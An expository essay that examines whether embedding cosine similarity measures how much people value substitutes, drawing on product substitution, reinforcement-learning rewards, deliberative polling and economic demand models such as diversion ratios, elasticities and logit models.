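# Semantic similarity as a measure of how much people value substitutes

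## What the practice is and what it assumes

Semantic similarity is a number that a computer program assigns to a pair of texts or images for how alike they are in meaning. Search engines use these numbers to match documents to queries. Engineers also use them to estimate how good one outcome would be for a person who wanted a different one. Online shops do this when an item runs out, and researchers do it when they train AI systems. At least one platform for public deliberation does it to judge whether the questions put to an expert panel reflect what participants wanted to ask.

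Suppose a customer orders a vegetarian lasagne from a delivery service that has run out of it. The service can offer beef lasagne or vegetable curry, and its software has to score each one as a replacement. A program that compares descriptions will probably rank the beef lasagne first, since both lasagnes are layers of pasta, sauce and cheese and their names share a word. Whether the customer agrees depends on why they ordered the vegetarian dish. A customer who has given up meat will accept only the curry, while one who eats everything and felt like pasta may be happy with the beef.

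The scoring usually starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text or image, so that items the model treats as alike lie close together. The lists are long (384 numbers in one popular small model), but each one can be pictured as an arrow in space. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they point in opposite directions. For embeddings a and b,

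cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b, the scalar product, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a.

Suppose text A has the embedding (3, 4) and text B has the embedding (4, 3). Their scalar product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each vector has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A third text, C, has the embedding (6, 8), which points the same way as A but is twice as long. The cosine of A and C is exactly 1, because the cosine divides out the lengths. The scalar product still depends on length, so it is 50 for A with C but 25 for A with itself.

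This formula uses no information about the customer, so a pair of dishes gets the same score for a vegetarian as for someone who felt like pasta. The score is also the same in both directions, although many meat-eaters would accept a vegetarian lasagne in place of a beef one and no strict vegetarian would accept the reverse.

### Three questions about a replacement

People often use a single similarity score to judge whether two descriptions are alike, whether a person would accept the replacement, and how much worse off that person would be with it. Any careful reader can judge likeness from the two texts alone, but acceptance also depends on the person and their situation. Even if we know that someone would accept the replacement, we can't infer the size of their loss. For example, two customers may both accept a curry as a replacement, one without hesitation and the other only because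 the shops are shut.

The delivery company DoorDash found in its own data that similarity did not reliably predict which substitutes customers would accept. *Evolving DoorDash's Substitution Recommendations Algorithm* (Lu, 2022) describes how the company began by recommending replacements whose names had a high cosine similarity to the name of the missing item. (The vectors came from weighted word counts, which are simpler than a trained embedding.) For a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, the method suggested other Coca-Cola products. But when DoorDash asked customers to rate suggestions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it found that buyers of the 12-pack preferred a 12-pack of Pepsi or Dr Pepper to a two-litre bottle of Coke. Quantity mattered more to them than brand. A thumbs-up shows that a customer accepts a substitute, but not how much they mind it.

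Likeness can also be confused with relatedness in general. A substitute is an outcome a person would take in place of another that is unavailable or has become more costly. A complement is an outcome that is worth more together with another, as a printer is with ink. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026), a report on a shared test for search systems, gives different models of television as an example of substitutes. There is some reason to expect similarity to identify substitutes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Complementary Signals Bridge Similarity Islands?*, observe that two similar phones naturally sit close together in an embedding space, while a phone and its charger sit far apart. But their method uses embedding similarity to sort products that customers buy together into substitute-like and complement-like groups, and they say explicitly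 that these groups are geometric stand-ins rather than verified labels. Because the groups are defined by similarity, they cannot serve as evidence that similarity identifies substitutes.

Purchase records offer a way to tell the two relations apart without comparing any descriptions. At Walmart, Garg, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Demand Transfer Estimation at Scale via Restricted Logit Modeling*, reason that the same customers tend to buy both of two substitutes over time, though seldom on the same trip. Bread and butter also share their customers, but those customers put them in the same basket. So the team computes an odds ratio for customers (how strongly buying one item goes with buying the other across a customer's whole history) and a second odds ratio for single baskets. Leaving aside a cap on extreme values, the score is

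r = customer ratio / (basket ratio + 1), rescaled to (r − 1) / (r + 1)

and a pair counts as substitutes above 0.6. With invented numbers, two brands of bread with a customer ratio of 8 and a basket ratio of 0.6 score 0.67 and pass. Bread and butter, with the same customer ratio and a basket ratio of 9, score −0.11.

### Ranking, distance and comparison between people

How accurate a score must be depends on how the software uses it. If the delivery service only offers the top-scoring dish, the scores just have to rank the dishes correctly. Rescaling them doesn't change the offer as long as the order stays the same.

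Averaging scores requires more than a correct ranking, because the distances between scores must also reflect how much more the customer values one dish than another. Suppose one way of running the kitchen yields a replacement that scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, while another always yields one that scores 0.6. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second way looks better. Squaring every score leaves the ranking of the dishes unchanged, but the averages become 0.41 and 0.36, so the first way looks better. Someone who knows only the customer's ranking cannot tell which result is right.

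Comparing scores between people requires a further assumption. If the service has one portion of curry left and gives it to the customer with the higher score for it, a score of 0.7 must mean the same benefit for both customers. Ranking each customer's preferences perfectly would not guarantee this. The assumption is easy to miss because cosine similarity scores are on the same scale, from −1 to 1, for every customer.

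### Similarity to a reference answer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by attaching a number, the reward, to each of its attempts and making high-reward attempts more likely. Where many different wordings would be correct, an exact match with a reference answer is too strict a test, and closeness in meaning is the natural alternative. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used it to improve a language model's Tibetan on translation and headline writing. Write y for the model's output, y* for the reference text and f for the embedding model. The similarity is s = cos(f(y), f(y*)), and the reward is

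R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ marks the minimal adequacy the model had already reached after a short round of ordinary training. If τ were 0.6, outputs with similarities of 0.5 and 0.6 would both receive a reward of 0, an output with a similarity of 0.8 would receive 0.5, and a perfect match would receive 1. The team added a second reward for keeping to one language because their multilingual embedding model could give high scores to text that mixed several.

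As a measure of value, the formula assumes that all substitutes below the threshold are equally worthless, that value above it rises linearly with the cosine, and that nothing can be better than the reference. The last assumption is reasonable for translation, because the reader wants the same meaning. It is a stronger assumption when the reference is what someone first wished for, because people sometimes end up preferring the replacement, yet no replacement can score above 1.

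*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses a finer-grained version of the same idea, BERTScore. It pairs each word or word fragment in the answer with the most similar one in the reference and averages the cosines. It then does the same from the reference to the answer and combines the two averages into one reward, so there is still no way for an answer to score higher than the reference itself would.

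This use requires the distances between scores to be meaningful, not just their order. Zhang and colleagues' training method draws eight outputs for each prompt. In its usual form, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three outputs have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, so training makes the middle output more likely. If the middle reward were 0.2 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the average would fall to 0.4 and training would make that output less likely. The method does not require comparisons between people as long as each group of outputs is scored against a single reference.

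### Similarity between a written goal and observed behaviour

A robot that earns a reward only when it has finished its task may go a very long time without earning anything. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common remedy, which is to reward closeness to the goal:

R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g))

Here s is the current state, g is the goal, φ and ψ map both into one space, and d is a distance in that space.

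RoboCLIP is a version that works from video. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, take a description such as "robot closing green drawer", embed it as a vector z_d, embed the video of a whole attempt as z_v, and pay the robot once, at the end:

reward = z_d · z_v at the final step, and 0 at every earlier step

The claim is that an attempt's value equals its similarity to the description. The measure of similarity is the scalar product, not the cosine, so unless the embedding model produces arrows of equal length, a video with a longer arrow can outscore one that points more exactly at the goal, as text C did above.

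A correct ranking of results would be enough to identify the best way of acting if each way led to one certain result. But robots slip and drawers stick, and training maximises the expected sum of rewards, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they can matter. Its reward starts from the cosine between the embedded scene and the embedded goal, then adds a bonus that follows an S-shaped curve centred on a cosine of 0.7. At the default settings, a rise in the cosine from 0.6 to 0.8 makes the bonus about 2.7 times as large. Before training, Zhang and colleagues used frames from successful attempts to check whether the underlying similarity rose as the task moved towards completion. The best variant got 72% of those forward steps right. This check tests only the ranking, so it doesn't support the spacing that the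 bonus magnifies.

### Similarity to past successes

Sometimes there is no reference answer, only a record of how earlier attempts went down with the public. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, train a small language model to write posts for the social network Bluesky without publishing any of them. Each draft y gets its reward from the archive of past posts y′:

R(y) = maximum over all y′ of sim(y, y′) × w(y′)

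The weight w(y′) is the past post's success, rescaled so that the least successful post in the archive gets 0 and the most successful gets 1. Success is a weighted sum of the post's likes, replies and reposts, minus its author's recent average. A reply counts four times as much as a like, and a repost counts nine times as much.

A draft with a similarity of 0.9 to a middling post of weight 0.5 scores 0.45, while a draft with a similarity of 0.6 to the biggest hit, which has a weight of 1, scores 0.6. The formula assumes that success carries over in proportion to similarity, so a text 60% similar to the hit is worth 60% as much. Multiplying the two numbers requires not only meaningful distances but also a true zero on both scales, and zero success here is just the result of the worst-performing post. Resembling a flop does not lower a draft's score, because the formula keeps only the highest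 product.

Pooling posts by many authors in the archive introduces comparison between people. Krishnan and Evans subtract each author's average because ten likes mean something different for an account with 1,000 followers than for one with 100,000. This removes differences in average between accounts but not differences in spread. A large account whose posts vary by hundreds of likes will still tend to supply the top weights, and a small account's best posts will fall somewhere in the middle.

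### A participant's own words as their utility

In a deliberative poll, members of the public discuss a policy in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time for only a few. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, wanted to audit whether the chosen questions represent the participants. For that they needed each participant's utility, meaning how much the participant values a question, for questions that the participant never rated. Their answer was

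u_i(q′) = cos(q_i, q′)

where q_i is the embedding of the question that participant i proposed and q′ the embedding of any other question. A participant's utility for a whole slate of questions, v_i(W), is their utility for the best question on it. The claim about value is the most direct of the four: a question is worth to a person exactly as much as it resembles the one they asked.

The audit applies a standard from voting theory, justified representation. With n participants and k questions on the slate, any group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve a question. The slate fails if, for some such group and some proposed question q that is not on the slate,

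the smallest u_i(q) in the group > the largest v_i(W) in the group

For the slate to fail, one person's utility for q thus has to exceed another person's utility for the slate, so the audit depends on comparing utilities between people. Say six participants share a slate of three questions, so that any two of them deserve one. Ana's utility is 0.9 for q and 0.7 for the slate. Ben's are 0.6 and 0.4. Both prefer q, but these two don't make the slate fail, because Ben's 0.6 for q is less than Ana's 0.7 for the slate. Now suppose Ben had phrased his question in plainer words and all his cosines came out 0.2 higher. His utilities become 0.8 and 0.6, and the slate fails, although nobody's preferences have changed. The distances between scores hardly matter to the audit, since squaring everyone's (positive) scores would leave every verdict the same.

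De and colleagues found that the slates chosen by human moderators failed the standard in half of the 12 sessions they examined. This finding depends on the inferred utilities. To support them, the team tested whether cosine similarity separates duplicate from non-duplicate questions on the website Quora. It does so fairly well, with a random duplicate pair scoring higher than a random non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time. They also showed that slates optimised with one embedding model do well under two others. But the Quora test measures similarity of meaning, and the models could agree because they share a bias. Neither check involved asking participants, and De and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the utilities with them because they were working from past events.

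Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, call the missing property preferential similarity, meaning that the more a person agrees with a text, the closer it lies to their own. Even their evaluation, which uses participants' votes and ratings, mainly tests whether a score ranks statements correctly for each participant. It is harder to find out whether a score of 0.7 means the same for one participant as for another.

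### Why the shortcut attracts

Semantic similarity is quick to compute and takes little work to set up. Reward-Zero takes about five milliseconds per video frame, and one sentence can replace a reward function that an expert would otherwise write by hand for each task. Semantic similarity also needs no preference data, which is often the main reason for using it. DoorDash had few labelled examples of good and bad replacements when it started selling groceries. De and colleagues knew very little about their participants beyond the questions those participants had proposed, and wanted a rule that a moderator could easily explain to the room, such as "We looked for questions like yours."

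Semantic similarity can also be computed for outcomes that nobody has ever rated or bought, because any outcome that someone can describe has an embedding. De and colleagues could score questions that a language model had just written. Garg and colleagues prefer purchase records where they have them, and use text similarity for new and slow-selling items, which have too few records. For those items, they use it only to rank candidates for the list of possible substitutes, which is about the least demanding use of the measure.

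DoorDash also kept using similarity after it had collected customer ratings. For canned green beans, a model trained on those ratings recommended canned corn. A later model that also used item embeddings recommended canned green peas, which Lu considers the better match. Adding the embeddings helped most for items with little feedback of their own. But the embeddings came from what DoorDash customers searched for, so they already contained some information about shoppers as well as item descriptions.

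## Choosing the measure of value that similarity must match

To find out whether similarity tracks the value of a substitute, we need to measure that value without comparing descriptions. Hamilton, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer substitution decisions*, note that economists measure cross-price elasticities, while marketing researchers have studied brand switching and what shoppers do when a product runs out. These measures can give different results for the same pair of goods. A similarity score may match one measure well and another badly, so the claim that similarity "predicts substitution" means little until we know which measure the researchers used.

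### Second choices and diversion ratios

The simplest measure is a person's second choice, which is what they pick when their first choice is unavailable. Suppose 100 customers want the vegetarian lasagne on a night when it has run out, and 45 take the vegetable curry, 15 take the beef lasagne and 40 cancel. The diversion ratio from one option to another is the share of people leaving the first who move to the second, so the ratio from the vegetarian lasagne is 45% to the curry and 15% to the beef lasagne. The 40% who cancel count as diversion to taking nothing.

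Researchers can collect second choices by taking an option away. In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025), Compiani, Morozov and Seiler had people choose one of ten books and then choose again from the other nine. The economists Conlon and Mortimer removed six top-selling products from vending machines, one or two at a time, and tracked how sales of the remaining products changed. Asking people for their second choice is cheaper. Britain's competition authority, which uses diversion ratios to assess mergers between retailers, asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed. It would often rather know how they would respond to a price rise, but too few surveyed shoppers would switch for that reason.

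The two questions have different answers because different people leave. If a car disappears from the market, everyone who would have bought it has to do something else. A small price rise drives away mainly the buyers who are most sensitive to price, many of whom have low incomes and may buy no car at all. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, estimated the difference using a standard demand model and 21 years of US car sales. Diversion from the Honda Accord to the Toyota Camry was about 3.8% when they removed the Accord and 3.2% when they raised its price slightly. Both figures are low because the model includes many cars. Across all cars, diversion to buying nothing was about 15% after a removal and 20% after a small price rise. In models of this kind, each individual's diversion ratio is the same in both cases, and only the mix of individuals changes.

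An average diversion ratio can also be a poor guide to what a particular person would switch to. In the same model, some simulated shoppers had a diversion ratio of about 10% from the Accord to the Cadillac DeVille, a luxury car. That is higher than any shopper's ratio from the Accord to the Camry. But the average for the DeVille was below 1%, because the shoppers who would switch to it were unlikely to want an Accord as their first choice. A system that scores replacements for one person needs data on the second choices of that person or of people with similar tastes.

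Second choices also do not show how much people mind the change, and they reflect convenience as well as liking. Qiu, Sawada and Sheu (2022), in *Win/Loss Data, Consumer Switching Costs*, point out that diversion is hard to measure when consumers face switching costs. Someone who moves to another plan from the same phone company may just want to avoid the paperwork of leaving.

### Cross-price elasticities

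The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in demand for one good when the price of another rises by 1%. Economists estimate it from records of sales and prices, so they don't need to take a product off the shelf or run a survey. Published estimates exist for goods including cars, cereals and computers. But prices rarely change at random. If a shop raises the price of ice cream during a heatwave, sales of ice lollies will go up, but mostly because of the weather.

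Given sales figures and own-price elasticities (the percentage change in demand for a good when its own price rises by 1%), we can convert cross-price elasticities into diversion ratios. Write ε_BA for the elasticity of B's demand to A's price, ε_AA for A's own-price elasticity, and q_A and q_B for the quantities sold. Then

D(A→B) = (ε_BA × q_B) / (|ε_AA| × q_A)

When A's price rises by 1%, B's sales rise by ε_BA per cent and A's fall by |ε_AA| per cent. Multiplying each percentage by that product's quantity sold gives the number of customers gained or lost, and dividing B's gain by A's loss gives the share of A's lost customers who went to B.

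The quantities matter because a large percentage of a small number can be fewer people than a small percentage of a large one. Conlon and Mortimer give an example in which product B has an elasticity of 0.03 and a 10% market share, while product C has an elasticity of 0.01 and a 35% share. To complete the example, suppose the market has 200,000 people, 1,000 of them buy A, and A's own-price elasticity is −2. If A raises its price by 1%, it loses 20 customers. B gains 6 of them (0.03% of 20,000) and C gains 7 (0.01% of 70,000). The diversion ratios are therefore 30% for B and 35% for C, although B's elasticity is three times as large.

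So ranking substitutes by elasticity can give a different order from ranking them by diversion. Elasticity measures how much B's sales depend on A's price, which is useful to B's seller. A service that has to replace A needs to know where A's customers go, so it should first convert the elasticities to diversion ratios. Converting diversion ratios to elasticities requires additional data. The survey question about a closed store yields only diversion ratios, because no price has changed.

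Elasticities have no direct meaning for outcomes without prices, such as a question for an expert panel or the final position of a robot's arm. Researchers testing similarity in those settings have to use one of the other measures.

### Compensating payments

Suppose that A is worth 10 to everyone, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0.5. If A disappears, everyone moves to B, so the diversion ratio from A to B is 100%, but each person loses nine tenths of the value they had. Now suppose that B is worth 9 and C is worth 8.9. Everyone still moves to B, so the diversion ratio is still 100%, but each person loses only a tenth. A similarity score that predicted diversion perfectly would be the same for B in both cases.

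The compensating payment measures this difference. It is the sum that would leave a person as well off with the substitute as with the original. If the units are pounds, it is £9 in the first case and £1 in the second. It is negative if the person prefers the substitute.

One way to measure the compensating payment is to offer people a choice between the lasagne and the curry, with a growing discount on the curry. If a customer chooses the lasagne when the curry is £2 off but the curry when it is £3 off, their compensating payment is between £2 and £3. Another way is to raise the price of the original until people stop buying it. In the first case above, A's buyers would stop after a rise of £9, and in the second after a rise of £1. In practice the two methods often give different sums, because people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to keep it.

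Economists can also infer the loss from how often people choose the original. In the logit model, a standard model of choice, each option has a fixed value for a person plus a random part that changes from one occasion to the next. If s is the probability that the person picks A, the average loss from removing A is

loss = −ln(1 − s)

in units of value. Dividing by the value that the person places on £1 turns this into money. Conlon and Mortimer derive an equivalent formula and observe that it requires only the person's probability of choosing A. It may seem strange that B does not appear in it. But a person with good alternatives to A would already pick them on some occasions, and this lowers s.

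We can apply the logit model to the two cases above, with the same values for A, B and C and a value of 0 for taking nothing. The diversion ratio from A to B is now about 51% in the first case and 52% in the second, so it still barely distinguishes them, while the losses are 8.3 and 0.9. This method is less practical when the loss is large, because the estimate depends entirely on how often people pick something other than A, and in the first case they do so only about twice in 10,000 occasions.

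Compensating payments are hard to compare between people because money is worth more to some than to others. In Conlon and Mortimer's car model, the value of a dollar to a buyer is inversely proportional to their income. If two people lose the same amount of value and one has three times the other's income, the richer person's compensating payment is three times as large. A delivery service that gave its last portion of lasagne to the customer who would need the largest payment would therefore favour the rich. For some substitutes, such as beef lasagne for a strict vegetarian, no payment is large enough.

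### Taking nothing, and taking what is popular

People who must pick a replacement will pick one even if they dislike every option. If B were worth −1 and C −2, everyone forced to choose would pick B, although they would all rather have nothing. So anyone who collects second choices has to let people decline. Otherwise they can't tell from the data whether people want a replacement or just dislike it least.

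Purchase records make this harder, because they usually don't include the people who looked and left. The analyst has to assume how many potential customers there were, and that assumption can greatly change the results. Conlon and Mortimer tested this with simulated data that imitate the US cereal market. When they tripled the number of servings that households might have bought, the estimated diversion to buying nothing rose from about 33% to 78%, and the combined diversion to the five closest substitutes fell from about 40% to 13%. Vassallo, in *The Use of Proportional Market Shares as Estimates of Diversion Ratios*, describes a related mistake in merger analysis. Analysts sometimes estimate diversion ratios from market shares, and if they ignore customers who leave the market altogether, their estimates are much too high.

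The use of market shares has some logic to it, since popular options attract people whatever they are leaving. The plain logit model, in which everyone has the same underlying tastes, makes this exact:

D(A→B) = s_B / (1 − s_A)

where s_A and s_B are the shares of all potential customers who choose A and B. Say 20% of the people who open a delivery app order vegetable curry, 40% order pizza and 10% order chickpea stew. If the curry runs out, the model sends 50% of its customers to pizza and 12.5% to the stew, although the stew is much more like the curry.

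Real customers don't behave exactly like this, but popularity is a surprisingly strong predictor. The plain logit always picks the best-selling other car as the closest substitute. For 95% of the entries in Conlon and Mortimer's car data, that pick matched the one from their full model, which allows for differences in taste. In the cereal data, a similar rule based on sales agreed with the full model only 64% of the time, mainly because it did not distinguish mushy cereals from the rest. These figures measure agreement between models, not how well either predicts what people did, and Conlon and Mortimer suspect that the car model may miss some differences in taste. Still, a similarity score that finds the right substitute most of the time may do no better than a list of bestsellers.

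Whether to adjust for popularity depends on the question. If the app can offer only one replacement to everyone, pizza may well be the best choice because it is popular. But if we want to know whether similarity adds anything, we should compare the actual diversion with the diversion expected from popularity alone. If 45% of the curry customers moved to the stew instead of the expected 12.5%, the similarity between the two dishes might explain the excess.

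### Satisfaction after receiving the substitute

Second choices and compensating payments usually depend on what people expect of a substitute. Those expectations can be wrong, and there is some evidence that similarity itself misleads people.

Huh, Vosgerau and Morewedge (2016), in *More Similar but Less Satisfying*, compared two kinds of substitute for a food that people craved. One came from the same category, such as shop-brand chocolate in place of gourmet chocolate, and the other came from a different category but served the same purpose, such as a granola bar. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *With Food, Similar Substitutes Are Less Satisfying*, 101 people judged sets of three foods in an online experiment. In one set, the desired food was a Chipotle burrito, and the substitutes were a shop-brand frozen burrito and KFC fried chicken. Participants thought the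 frozen burrito was more similar and more likely to satisfy the craving, but they expected to enjoy the fried chicken more. Even before anyone had eaten, the better substitute depended on whether the researchers asked about satisfying the craving or about enjoyment.

In the laboratory, participants tasted a piece of gourmet chocolate and then chose between chocolate-covered peanuts and a granola bar. Most chose the peanuts, and those with the strongest cravings were the most likely to do so. When participants could taste both substitutes before choosing, they were equally likely to choose either one.

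To see which substitute worked better, Huh and colleagues measured how much gourmet chocolate people ate afterwards. People who had eaten a granola bar ate less of it than those who had eaten the chocolate peanuts, and about as much as those who had been eating gourmet chocolate the whole time. So the chocolate peanuts, which most people had chosen, did less to satisfy the craving.

Huh and colleagues explain the finding as a contrast effect. When a substitute closely resembles the original, people compare the two and notice that the substitute is worse. A granola bar is harder to compare with gourmet chocolate, so its shortcomings are less obvious. Huh and colleagues make an exception for substitutes of the same quality as the original, because comparison doesn't make those look worse. The finding therefore applies to cheap imitations, whose descriptions can be very similar to those of the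 real thing, but not to replacing one good brand of cola with another.

These experiments are suggestive but not conclusive. They concern food cravings, and it is unclear how far the effect extends to other kinds of outcome. Eating less chocolate is also an indirect sign of satisfaction, since people may stop because they are full. There seems to be no published replication or critical reply.

If the effect is real, second choices can be a misleading test of similarity, because people who have not tried the substitutes may themselves choose by similarity. A similarity score would then predict their choices well, but it would reproduce their mistake. Second choices are better evidence when they come from people who know the options. DoorDash's customers are a reasonable example, since they had presumably drunk both Coke and Pepsi before.

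Familiarity also affects which substitutes people accept. Zeyveld (2025), in *Essays in Empirical Industrial Organization*, used records from a supermarket chain that picks substitutes for out-of-stock items in online orders. Customers were less likely to accept a substitute from a brand they had never tried. But some who received one learned that they liked the brand and later bought it. For these customers, the decision to accept or reject the substitute is a poor measure of its eventual value.

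The timing of a satisfaction survey also matters, because an early survey could understate how much a substitute helps. Chicago Booth's *Dispelling a common marketing mistake* reports research by Xianchi Dai and Ayelet Fishbach on foods that people had to go without. College students' cravings for dishes from their home towns grew over time when they had no good substitutes, but faded when they did. During Passover, the researchers twice asked Jewish participants who were avoiding leavened food how much they missed it. Participants whom the researchers had reminded of matzah, the unleavened substitute, missed leavened food less as the week went on.

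Satisfaction ratings come only from people who received the substitute. If the service lets customers refuse it, those who would have hated it will be missing from the data and the average will be too high. Nobody can report how satisfied they would have been with the option they didn't get. To compare two substitutes fairly, researchers have to assign them at random and ask everyone the same question after the same delay. Even then, two equally satisfied people may give different ratings.

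### Matching the measure to the use

Similarity scores used to rank replacements should be compared with people's second choices, and people must be free to choose nothing. The second choices should come from the same kind of event the system will face. A shop that runs out of stock should look at what people do when a product is missing, while a shop that expects its costs to rise should look at how people respond to small price changes. If only elasticities are available, the shop should convert them into diversion ratios. It should also check that similarity predicts second choices better than popularity does, and prefer choices made by people who have tried the options.

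When the task is to price a loss, similarity should be compared with compensating payments. Such tasks include deciding how much to refund a customer and whether a replacement is good enough to justify saving money on the original. The same comparison applies to any system that averages scores over uncertain results, as in the kitchen example and most reinforcement learning. A system that has to weigh one person's loss against another's also needs an explicit rule for how much a pound is worth to each of them.

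When similarity is used to score an outcome that someone has already received, it should be compared with their satisfaction afterwards or with later behaviour, such as whether they order the same item again. Ratings that customers give before the food arrives measure what they expect, as second choices do.

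## When similarity would equal substitutability

In some economic models, similar goods are close substitutes, and in one of them the cosine similarity between two goods gives the exact strength of substitution. These models are the best theoretical argument for scoring a replacement by its similarity to the original. But the argument applies to a set of embeddings only if they meet the models' assumptions, some of which are hard to meet.

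### Goods as bundles of characteristics

In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, Lancaster (1966) assumed that each good supplies several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that people care about these characteristics. Earlier theory started from preferences between the goods themselves. On Lancaster's view, a customer who orders a vegetarian lasagne wants pasta, a hot meal and no meat, and will judge any other dish by how well it meets those wants.

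A characteristics model describes each good by a vector x with one entry per characteristic. In the simplest version, a person puts a weight on each characteristic, and the good's value to them is the scalar product w · x. If good k replaces good j, the person loses

loss = w · (x_j − x_k)

The loss can't exceed the length of w times the distance between the two vectors, so two goods that nearly match on everything a person values must be worth nearly the same to them. The reverse isn't true, because a gain on one characteristic can make up for a loss on another. Suppose a hotel guest values quiet and a sea view equally. A quiet room without a view is (1, 0), and a noisy room with a view is (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0, but the guest doesn't mind which one they get. So even with perfect vectors, high similarity is better evidence that a replacement is good than low similarity is that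 it is bad.

### Red buses and blue buses

The logit model turns such values into predictions about choices. The probability of choosing option j is

P(j) = e^(v_j) / (sum of e^(v_k) over all options k)

where v_j is the fixed part of the value. In the plain version, each option's random part is independent of the others, so the similarity between two options has no effect on substitution.

Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard example of what goes wrong. Commuters can travel by car or by bus, and both take the same time, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Suppose that some of the buses are red and the rest are blue, and that the analyst lists them as separate options. All three options have the same value, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The model therefore predicts that a third of drivers would switch to the bus just because some buses were painted a different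 color.

Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, traces the error to independence from irrelevant alternatives, the property that the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is available. Cars and blue buses started at one to one, so that ratio has to hold when the red buses arrive. Betancourt adds that the prediction would be reasonable if the extra buses shortened the wait or freed up seats, because they would then offer drivers something new.

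The flaw affects second choices too. If the red buses stop running, the plain logit predicts that half of their passengers will drive, although nearly all would surely take a blue bus. A commuter on the red bus probably has a reason for taking the bus that the analyst didn't record, such as an office next to the bus stop, and that reason applies equally to blue buses.

### Differences in taste

A mixed logit allows for such reasons by letting the weight on each attribute vary from person to person. Suppose half the commuters add 3 to the value of any bus and the other half subtract 3. With only red buses, half of all commuters drive. When blue buses are added, the share who drive falls to 47%, rather than the 33% a plain logit would predict. If the red buses stop running, 88% of their passengers move to the blue ones.

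McFadden and Train's *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* proves that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can come as close as we like to any model in which people pick the option with the highest utility. The form of the model therefore restricts the analyst very little, and its predictions depend mainly on which attributes the analyst includes and how tastes for them vary.

To see which goods compete for the same customers, we can ask whether people who especially like one also like the other. Write β_i for person i's weights and Σ for the covariance matrix of these weights across people. The diagonal of Σ records how much people differ in the weight they put on each attribute, and the other entries record which weights tend to go together. Person i's taste-driven utility for good j is β_i · x_j, and across the population

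covariance of β_i · x_j and β_i · x_k = x_j′ Σ x_k

The prime turns the column x_j into a row, so x_j′ x_k is the ordinary scalar product. If d_i is β_i minus the average weights, the covariance is the average of (x_j′ d_i)(d_i′ x_k). The average of d_i d_i′ is Σ by definition, so the covariance equals x_j′ Σ x_k. Christensen and Compiani (2026), in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, use the same expression for all pairs of goods at once. The bus example has a single attribute, equal to 1 for a bus and 0 for a car, and its weight has a variance of 9. The covariance is therefore 9 between the two buses and 0 between a bus and the car.

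Now suppose that tastes have the same variance σ² for every attribute and that the weights vary independently. The covariance becomes

σ² (x_j · x_k) = σ² ‖x_j‖ ‖x_k‖ cos(x_j, x_k)

If every dimension has equal weight and all the vectors have the same length, this is a fixed multiple of the cosine.

The weights in Σ reflect how much people disagree about an attribute, not how much they care about it. Everyone wants their dinner hot, so heat doesn't affect which dishes compete for the same customers. Goods can also appeal to the same people without having any attributes in common. Suppose people who like meat-free food also tend to like organic food, with a covariance of 0.5 between the two weights. A dish that is only meat-free, (1, 0), and one that is only organic, (0, 1), then have a taste covariance of 0.5 but a cosine of 0. Diversion ratios also depend on popularity, so even the right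 covariance is not enough to determine them.

### A demand system with the cosine in it

In a mixed logit, similar goods are substitutes because people differ in their tastes. *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly* (Pellegrino, 2023) gets a similar result from a single consumer who represents the whole market and buys some of every good. In this model, similar goods are substitutes because each additional unit of a characteristic is worth less to the consumer than the one before.

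Each good j has a vector a_j of shared characteristics, scaled to length 1. It also supplies one unit of a unique characteristic that no other good has. If the consumer buys q_j units of each good, their totals of the shared characteristics are

z = A q

where A is the table with the vectors a_j as its columns. The total of each unique characteristic is just q_j. The consumer's utility, before paying for anything, is quadratic in both kinds:

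U = α × [sum over k of (g_k z_k − ½ z_k²)] + (1 − α) × [sum over j of (h_j q_j − ½ q_j²)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on shared characteristics, and g and h set how much the first unit of each characteristic is worth.

The next step is to replace z with Aq, so that U depends only on the quantities. The linear terms combine into b · q, where b_j is what the consumer would pay for the first unit of good j if nothing else were for sale. The squared terms combine into

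−½ [α q′A′A q + (1 − α) q′q] = −½ q′ [I + α(A′A − I)] q

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix A′A contains the scalar product of every pair of vectors. Because the vectors all have length 1, these are cosines, and the diagonal entries are 1. So the matrix M = α(A′A − I) has zeros on the diagonal and α times the cosine everywhere else. (Pellegrino's own letter for it is Σ, but it is not the taste covariance above.)

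The consumer buys each good up to the point where one more unit is worth exactly its price. Differentiating U with respect to q therefore gives

p = b − (I + M) q

or, for a single good,

p_j = b_j − q_j − α × [sum over k ≠ j of cos(a_j, a_k) × q_k]

Each extra unit of good k lowers the price people will pay for good j by α times the cosine between the two. In this sense, substitutability is exactly proportional to the cosine. Pellegrino takes the cosines from the product descriptions in US public companies' annual filings and reports a close match with published elasticities for a sample of company pairs.

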